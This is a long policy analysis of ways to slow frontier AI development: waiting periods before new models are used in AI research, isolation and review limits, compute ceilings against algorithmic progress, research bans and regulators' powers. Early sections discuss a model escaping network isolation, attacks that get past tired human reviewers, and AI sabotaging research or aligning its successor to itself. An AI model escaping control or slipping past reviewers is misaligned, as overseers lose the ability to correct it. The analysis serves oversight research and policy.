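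Network isolation supports one of the better control arguments, because inspectors can check a network connection without knowing anything about the model's goals. The developer can also test the isolation by having a capable model try to escape. Still, an ordinary mistake can undo it, as happened in OpenAI's September escape.

How well limits on run length work depends heavily on the reviewers. Suppose a person must approve a model's work after every five steps. A 32-step attack would have to pass six reviews. If each review independently had a 30% chance of catching the attack, it would get through 12% of the time. If the reviewers were tired and each review had only a 2% chance of catching it, it would get through 89% of the time.

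The regulator would also have to decide how to measure a run. A one-hour limit allows more work as models get faster. A model can also leave notes for its next run, so many short runs can add up to a long one. The regulator could instead limit the amount of work, for example by how long it would take a skilled person, but that is much harder to measure.

### Amodei's waiting period

The most concrete proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes future systems that might handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new models. Each system would speed up work on the next, and Forethought thinks this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive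 self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control of AI.

Amodei wants to limit the use of AI in AI research without banning it entirely, drawing the line somewhere between existing uses and full automation. Companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. Under full automation, models would build their successors, which would build their own, without human involvement or understanding.

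He proposes a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", in a passage quoted by Lifland. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI.

The rule would apply earlier than rules about public release. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, finds that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Delaying this use would give human researchers time to study a model before it influenced its successor.

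Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Mynavi News reports that the company will still use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei calls this an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the period.

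Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the trial hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during the waits. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do.

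AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, with companies using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. One reason is to delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

### What the delay does to a cycle of self-improvement

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the models after that take 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days. If the developer has to wait before using each new model, it keeps working with the newest one it is allowed to use and switches when the next becomes available.

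With a 90-day wait, for example, the developer finishes the first new model on day 120 but can't use it until day 210. By then it has done 90 of the 120 days' work on the second model at the old speed. It does the remaining 30 days' work in 15 and finishes on day 225 instead of on day 180.

| Model | Day finished, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
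| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 | 225 |
| Third | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 |
| Fourth | 225 | 246 | 300 | 330 |
| Fifth | 233 | 261 | 330 | 360 |

The fifth model arrives about four weeks late with a 14-day wait and about four months late with a 90-day wait. Both delays are much shorter than the four waits combined, because people and older models continue the research. Real progress would be less regular, and chip shortages could slow it at any stage.

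Holding back a new model delays research only slightly while AI contributes little to it. If the model sped up research by only 10%, holding it back for 90 days would delay research by about eight days. The delay grows as self-improvement gets stronger, which is what a regulator would want.

But the wait doesn't limit how many models a developer can build while earlier ones are waiting. In the 90-day example, the developer finishes the fifth model on day 360, before it can use the third in research. A regulator worried about this could forbid developers to finish a new model until the previous one had completed its wait, so each generation would take at least 90 days.

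Lifland reaches fairly similar numbers with a more detailed model. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait beginning in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are all medians of wide distributions.

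By contrast, he estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, during which research continued, pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, keeping every new model out of research for two weeks would slow progress more than postponing a training run for six weeks.

### What it leaves untouched

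The model already has all its abilities during the waiting period, so someone could steal it or use it in a cyberattack, and the rule wouldn't stop the developer from selling it. Human researchers could keep improving algorithms, and the developer could keep buying chips. When the period ended, the developer could use the model for research regardless of what its staff had learned about it, unless the agency intervened. The waiting period therefore limits the speed of progress, and would become a ceiling only if the agency kept extending it until the developer met stated conditions.

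The rule's effect also depends on what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. Lifland's estimates assume, generously, that it covers every incremental improvement, but a developer that made many small upgrades could argue that none of them qualified. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, so its commitment, read literally, doesn't cover research use of an unfinished version.

The safety exemption is another problem, because better oversight tools or more reliable models can also speed up ordinary development. Larsen and Dean admit they can't draw a clear line between capabilities research and other research. For their proposal, a cap on research compute, they would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Applied to the waiting period, that definition would block a good deal of alignment research, while a looser one would let developers relabel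 capability work as safety work.

Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every computing job, including who ran it and what code and data it used, for auditors to check. Auditors could also use the logs to tell whether a company had used a new model too early. Larsen and Dean worry most about evasions such as misclassified research and work done on outside computers, and they think these could happen without deliberate deception.

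Regulators could restrict particular kinds of research instead of new models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This approach wouldn't restrict harmless uses of a new model, but someone would have to identify the dangerous research in advance. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

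### Building systems that don't act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would rather avoid building general-purpose agents than restrain them afterwards. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that current training methods, which reward models for imitating or pleasing people, can produce goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation. In their view, the danger comes from combining intelligence with goals and the means to act on them.

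"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes building AI that is intelligent but has little ability to pursue goals or act in the world. This "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities with its answers. It could help human scientists, or estimate whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action.

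This was a research plan, not a working system. The developer would also need a trustworthiness argument instead of an inability argument, because they would have to show that a very capable system has no goals of its own.

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face defend a narrower ban in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give up, from models that only process text to agents that write and run their own code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people increase at each level, and they would ban only the highest. One of their examples is from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated a Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

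The false alarm is good evidence for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions. It is weaker evidence for limiting autonomy in ordinary software work, where mistakes are often reversible and requiring constant human approval would remove much of the benefit.

Gwern Branwen argued against relying on passive systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected agents to win commercially because they don't have to wait for a person at every step. He also expected them to become more intelligent, since they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. His commercial prediction has largely come true, so developers probably won't stay with passive systems unless a rule also binds their competitors.

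### Who can add autonomy back?

The main objection to all these limits is that whoever holds a model can easily make it more autonomous. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains how "agent harnesses" such as Codex and Claude Code do this. They are software around the model that breaks a large project into tasks it can handle, so a model that only answers questions can carry out long pieces of work.

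The same method might work on a Scientist AI. A user could ask which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Even if the system had no goals of its own, it and the user would together act as an agent. Bengio's design could still reduce the risk of a model pursuing goals nobody gave it, but it would protect much less against a malicious user.

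The objection is weakest for models that customers can reach only through the developer's chat service, because the developer runs every step and can cut off long tasks or refuse access to tools. The objection is stronger when customers can connect their own software, since a program on a customer's computer can send the model a series of harmless-looking questions. The developer can look for suspicious patterns across an account, but an attacker can spread the work over several accounts.

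Developers can remove the limits on their internal models at any time, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so. A limit on internal use therefore needs outside inspectors.

The objection is strongest for open-weight and stolen models, because the developer no longer controls how they run. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, which are about six months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggests the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months. If developers keep publishing such models, a limit on the autonomy of today's best closed models might last only three to nine months before anyone could download a similar model and run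 it without restrictions.

The regulator would have to limit the ability of open-weight models before developers publish them. Limits on building successors would be harder for downloaders to get around than limits on tools or run length. Someone who downloads a model can quickly give it a harness and an internet connection, but not the data centre it would need to train a frontier successor. Rival developers may already have large enough data centres, so a waiting period on building successors would have to apply to them too.

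## What does algorithmic progress do to a fixed ceiling?

If a government limited training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and didn't change the limit for years, developers would still build better models under it as algorithms and data improved.

Effective compute takes this into account. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a developer finds a way to do with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP what took 3×10<sup>24</sup> a year earlier. Its effective compute has tripled, although its chips perform no more operations than before. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year and the limit is *L*, then after *t* years

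effective compute = *L* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

The largest publicly known run, for Grok 4, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 500 times the limit in this example. A developer under the limit would catch up with that run once *g*<sup>*t*</sup> reached 500, which takes ln 500 / ln *g* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP does the work of 5×10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|
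| 3 times | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 1.5 |

### Where these rates come from

Researchers measured this kind of progress in image recognition before measuring it in language models. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

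The rate of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of 230 models that covers only pretraining and whose data end in 2023. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The rate of 6 times a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. The paper estimated how far extra compute moves a model up that scale when the training method stays the same, and credited the remaining improvement to better algorithms and data. The compute estimate relied on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. Depending on the family, the 95% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year.

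The two highest rates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. Using models released from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each of a series of test scores had fallen. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores with better data was about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

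The method is sensitive to individual models. At one score, the trend starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with perhaps a tenth of the compute, and Scher doesn't believe that algorithms improved tenfold in that week. After a reader objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 were driving the result, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model. The average fell from about 60 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The same reader forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in a year, which is still much more than 3-fold.

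The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher includes some gains from post-training, which the 2024 study leaves out. He also measures catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. The data are also poor because companies rarely disclose their compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both of the lower estimates, now guesses about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

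Under a ceiling, both kinds of progress would matter, one after the other. Models trained with well over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP already exist, and as long as people can use them, developers under the limit can learn from their outputs. During that period, the catch-up rate is the one to worry about. Once the capped models match the old ones, developers have no stronger models to copy, and further progress depends on new discoveries.

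### Would progress continue at that rate?

Some of the measured algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI's figures from the study.

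Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and attribute 88% of the efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more at larger scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A fixed limit would stop gains of this kind from growing. For example, a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type would seem to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but only doubles in efficiency once, with no growth after that, when compared with ordinary transformers.

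Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and they extrapolate to runs more than 10,000 times as large. Anson Ho also notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this improvement more easily.

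Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by training small models on combinations of one published training method and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest method cut it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the 500-fold gap would take almost 14 years to close. This rate is probably too low for frontier models, because the training runs were tiny, the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the study left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

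A limit on compute doesn't stop a company from filtering its data better or paying experts to write more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points out that recent models were trained on vast amounts of synthetic math and code designed to raise benchmark scores. Some of the measured gain may therefore be narrow. This does little to reassure a regulator worried about weapons, because a developer could also design data to teach a dangerous skill.

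Algorithmic research often needs little computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. Half would have been possible on eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

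He counted only published experiments, so failed attempts and later tests at larger scale are missing. The median compute used for an innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028.

Barnett's conclusion looks right for a ceiling as high as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Researchers need large tests because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But under this ceiling they would only be looking for methods that work at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or less, and they could test those at full size.

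Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, have a model in which a limit could bite much harder. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute spent on experiments, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* how much extra experiments help. In the long run, efficiency grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of efficiency. If *E* stopped growing, efficiency would grow by a smaller factor each year. With *β* = 1, for example, it would rise by the same amount every year. A developer whose efficiency tripled in the first year would then be 11 times as efficient after five years, compared with 243 times if it had tripled every year.

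However, a ceiling on each training run doesn't hold *E* constant. A company that isn't allowed to do one run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can use the same chips for 500 experiments of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each. To get the slowdown in this model, a regulator would also have to cap total research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing power is the only thing holding research back, so adding human or artificial researchers makes no difference. If that is wrong, AI systems could speed up the search for better algorithms while every training run stayed under the limit. Doubling the speed of research would raise the yearly gain from 3-fold to 9-fold, and the 500-fold gap would close in 2.8 years instead of 5.7.

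Whether the process would then speed itself up depends on the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement speeds up the next. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. Anson Ho thinks they are too low in one respect, because they are based on efficiency growing only threefold a year, and too high in another, because they count gains from larger training runs as the result of research. He leans against an explosion, but gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would bring something like a 100,000-fold gain in a year. Progress at that rate would close the gap in under seven months.

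Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could do much of the work of improving datasets by training small models on different data and comparing the results.

### Gains after pretraining

A developer can also improve a model without changing its pretraining. Researchers often measure these gains by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

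Epoch AI lists several estimates of how much training compute post-training improvements are worth. Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements such as tools and better prompting in 2023, and found that a single technique was usually worth 5 to 30 times more training compute. Ho and Berg estimated that the first reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly 10 times more compute on science and mathematics tests. By that estimate, if a regulator had set a 500-fold margin before reasoning models arrived, they would have cut it to 50-fold on those tests. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year for post-training as a whole, without explaining it.

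Reasoning takes more computation each time someone uses the model, and a limit on training compute doesn't count it. The added expense may not deter an attacker. Scher cites a study in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each, and argues that whether a model can do such a task at all matters more than how long it has to think.

Distillation can also save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, an early small model trained to copy a larger one, kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the compute. More recently, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a gain comes from distillation, because developers don't always disclose it.

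Multiplying all these numbers together would be a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold gain when they combined their pretraining improvements, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Gains from tools, reasoning and distillation may overlap too. Still, each of them is large compared with a year of progress at the lower estimates, and a new technique of this kind can improve a model already in use.

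### Lowering the limit or leaving a margin

The regulator could offset algorithmic progress by dividing the limit by *g* each year, which would hold effective compute constant.

Lowering the limit to offset efficiency gains requires knowing *g*, the rate of those gains. If the regulator cut the limit threefold a year while efficiency grew 16-fold, effective compute would still grow more than fivefold a year, and the 500-fold gap would close in 3.7 years.

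The limit would also soon become too low to enforce. If it were cut threefold each year, it would be 3.7×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP after three years. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft treaty would leave outside monitored data centres, could do that much computation in about 54 days. If it were cut 16-fold each year, a single H100 could reach the limit after three years in under six days of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips also improve, giving about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more chips, or monitor a great many from the start.

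A regulator could instead set a wide margin at the start and leave the limit unchanged. To last five years, the margin would have to be 243-fold if efficiency triples each year, and about a million-fold if it grows 16-fold each year. If the danger began at 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with present methods, the first margin would put the limit near 2×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the second near 5×10<sup>20</sup>. Either limit would forbid a huge range of models that would be harmless in the first year.

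MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is about 150 times below a speculative estimate of the training compute for Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic added precautions in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, that margin will last about four and a half years. If efficiency grows 16-fold every year, the margin will last less than two years and run out by about early 2027.

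A limit on log-perplexity would catch more efficient pretraining but miss most gains from post-training and reasoning.

A better use of such scores may be to correct the compute limit. Each year, the regulator could find the least compute that any training run had used to reach a fixed score. If that was a sixth of the previous year's figure, the regulator would cut the limit to a sixth. The correction would come up to a year late, so the limit would still need a margin, but a much smaller one than if it had to last five years. Developers would also have a reason to hide their most efficient methods. If progress stayed fast, the limit would still end up too low to enforce.

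### Banning some research

The remaining remedy is to slow *g* itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many scattered computers. The treaty bans some of this research outright and allows the rest under monitoring. Each government must make the banned research illegal and prevent it from taking place.

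If research continued anyway, the draft's list of permitted training methods would offer some protection, since it would include only algorithms that predate the treaty. MIRI describes the remaining risk as a gamble, because someone might secretly find methods good enough to build superintelligence with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about two weeks.

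Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could tell whether others were obeying a ban on frontier AI research, but leaves open which research to forbid. Few people can advance the frontier, probably tens of thousands, and most of them would obey the law. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

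If progress fell in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10% would make every period in the table at the start of this section ten times as long, so even at 16 times a year the gap would last 22 years. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who continued would be unusually determined and could pursue the most promising ideas first.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or prevent violations. For companies that governments know about, he favours automated tools. For example, an AI system could read a company's code for signs of banned research and report only violations, so that inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. It is hard, though, to prove to outsiders that the system reads all the code and that nobody can trick it. Governments could also station auditors in the company, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

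He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most with secret projects. Governments could pay informants and offer their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays its informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A group that found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would then have trouble using it on a large cluster.

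Finding the hidden chips is the hardest part. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and eight were enough to develop half of the innovations Barnett studied. At present a secret project also needs experts, who could reveal it. If AI systems learn to do the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

Scher therefore suggests preventing developers from building models that can do AI research. A treaty might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. These limits would make new models much less useful to programmers. The regulator would also have to show, once again, that a model lacks an ability, which Scher says nobody can yet do reliably. The proposal also comes late, since METR finds that current models are already speeding up research at Anthropic.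 Governments would have to keep existing models from being stolen or used for banned research.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Inspectors might monitor researchers' computers, interview them and review their papers before publication. A narrow ban would need less of this, but if it covered only new algorithms, developers could go on improving their data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains. Scher expects data improvements to be hard to define in law and to detect.

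## What powers would a national regulator need?

A ceiling bars developers from building certain models as well as selling them, so a regulator needs legal power over a training run from before it starts until long after it ends. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has most of that power.

Take a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4's, spread evenly over 100 days.

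| Stage | Power the regulator needs | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Require notice | No | Yes, if the developer will sell the model in the EU |
| Before training | Refuse approval | No | No |
| During training | Test unfinished versions | Only if the developer agrees | No clear power |
| During training | Order a stop | No law written for this | No clear power |
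| After training | Restrict use inside the company | No, but California requires reports | Mostly no |
| At and after release | Block or withdraw the model | In practice, through export controls | Can restrict or withdraw, but doesn't approve in advance |
| Throughout | Punish violations | State fines | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

### From notice to penalties

In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The example run would reach that threshold in two days, but the developer would know this in advance from its plans, so the notice could arrive before training began. Even then, the Commission could not refuse permission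 for the run.

To test unfinished versions, inspectors would need the right to enter the company and demand a copy of the model. American developers currently arrange such tests by agreement. Diario TI reports that Anthropic works with METR, the UK institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, but only once the model is on the market.

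An order to stop has to take effect quickly. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests several ways to limit an agency's power, including requiring it to go to court for every remedy. That suggestion applies to released models. If the same rule covered training and the court took 30 days to rule, the developer could complete almost a third of the example run before the judgment.

A temporary stop with fast court review would work better. It is less harsh than it sounds, because the developer keeps the unfinished model and can resume training. If Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million were spread evenly over 100 days, a week's stop would cost about $34 million, or less if the company used the chips for other work.

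California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of trained models, but the state can't forbid that use.

The US government used export controls, not a law written for AI, to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to the South African news site TechCentral, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed the controls after Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that in one case it wrote an exploit. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as aimed at foreign use, but Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol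 or playbook.

By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that in October the government had still not published the framework behind these decisions.

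The European Commission has published rules, and since August 2026 it has been able to make developers restrict, withdraw or recall a model and to fine those that refuse.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of what Grok 4 cost to train. A company racing for a lead of a few months could decide to pay the fine and carry on. Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, and a regulator enforcing a cap on AI capabilities would need penalties at least that strong.

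### How far the EU reaches into the laboratory

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. But a company that sells a model must assess the risks of developing it as well as using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary code of practice under which they assess risks throughout a model's life, including training. So the Commission can learn a good deal about a model still in development, provided the developer plans to sell it in Europe.

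The Act mostly doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for itself. According to its preamble, the duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer using an unreleased model to help build its successor would probably claim this exemption. The Commission could reply that the work is essential to the next product, and the text doesn't settle the question. This is the Act's most serious gap for a ceiling on AI research, because a model can do that research without ever being sold.

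### Who would hold the power?

Amodei backed bills in California, New York and Illinois that required only transparency, but by June he thought such laws were no longer enough, according to The Decoder. His November principles would fill most of the gaps in the table.

Under the first, companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The third would require companies to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. (His other two principles are the waiting period for AI research and blocking by capability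 threshold.)

Mowshowitz supports all three but doubts that they effectively constrain companies. He thinks a company could satisfy the letter of a risk-assessment rule without taking it seriously, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and keeps another as its own policy. He also says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

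Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected in September that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or even close it, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. She said the evaluators look like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their findings. The November version of Amodei's proposal partly addresses her objection, since regulators could block a model based on what evaluators found. It would address the objection better if the government chose the evaluators. Amodei would allow them to be government staff or licensed private organisations.

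Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different body in July. TechCentral compares it to Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

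Amodei would give the final decision to a public agency with powers set out in law, and Hassabis to an industry-funded board answerable to the government. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts the voluntary stage would achieve much, because international standards bodies have worked when non-compliance carried real penalties.

For enforcing a ceiling, when the regulator first sees a model matters more than who sits on its board. Hassabis's proposed body would first see a model when it was nearly ready for release. By then the developer would have built it and might have used it in research for months. Even if its tests were compulsory, the body could limit which models were released but not which were developed.

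### Regulating companies instead of models

Any of these bodies needs a rule about whom it covers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulation should cover companies, such as those that spend very large sums on AI research, instead of models above some amount of compute. They reason that compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities. Many dangers also come from how a company works, such as weak security or careless internal use, and a law that covers only individual models can miss them.

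Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if its models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits notice, inspections and control of internal use, which all concern the company as a whole. It can't replace the ceiling itself, which has to limit what a covered company may build. It would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to exceed the ceiling, so the regulator would need some power over any developer whose model did so.

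### Why voluntary restraint is not enough

The 2026 pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies described as costly, are the best evidence that developers can restrain themselves. Anthropic delayed pretraining and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. It also says it found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but by the end of November it had rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for self-improvement. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments can endanger the public.

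Outsiders also can't easily check why a developer paused or what the pause cost it. Critics on social media accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they didn't obviously punish the delay. Inspectors with access to the company's plans could tell whether it gave something up by pausing or was already behind schedule.

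Competition law makes it hard for the companies to solve the problem by agreeing to stop together. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output especially harshly. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The EU's founding treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements that promote progress and benefit consumers, but a pact to slow progress would be hard to justify on those grounds.

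This is a serious problem for OpenAI's plan, which relies on limits agreed among companies. Companies could more safely agree to run the same tests than agree not to train above a certain score. They may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and once a legislature sets a ceiling, each company can obey it without an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic's delay is much less of a problem because the company acted alone.

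### Capture, incumbents and official discretion

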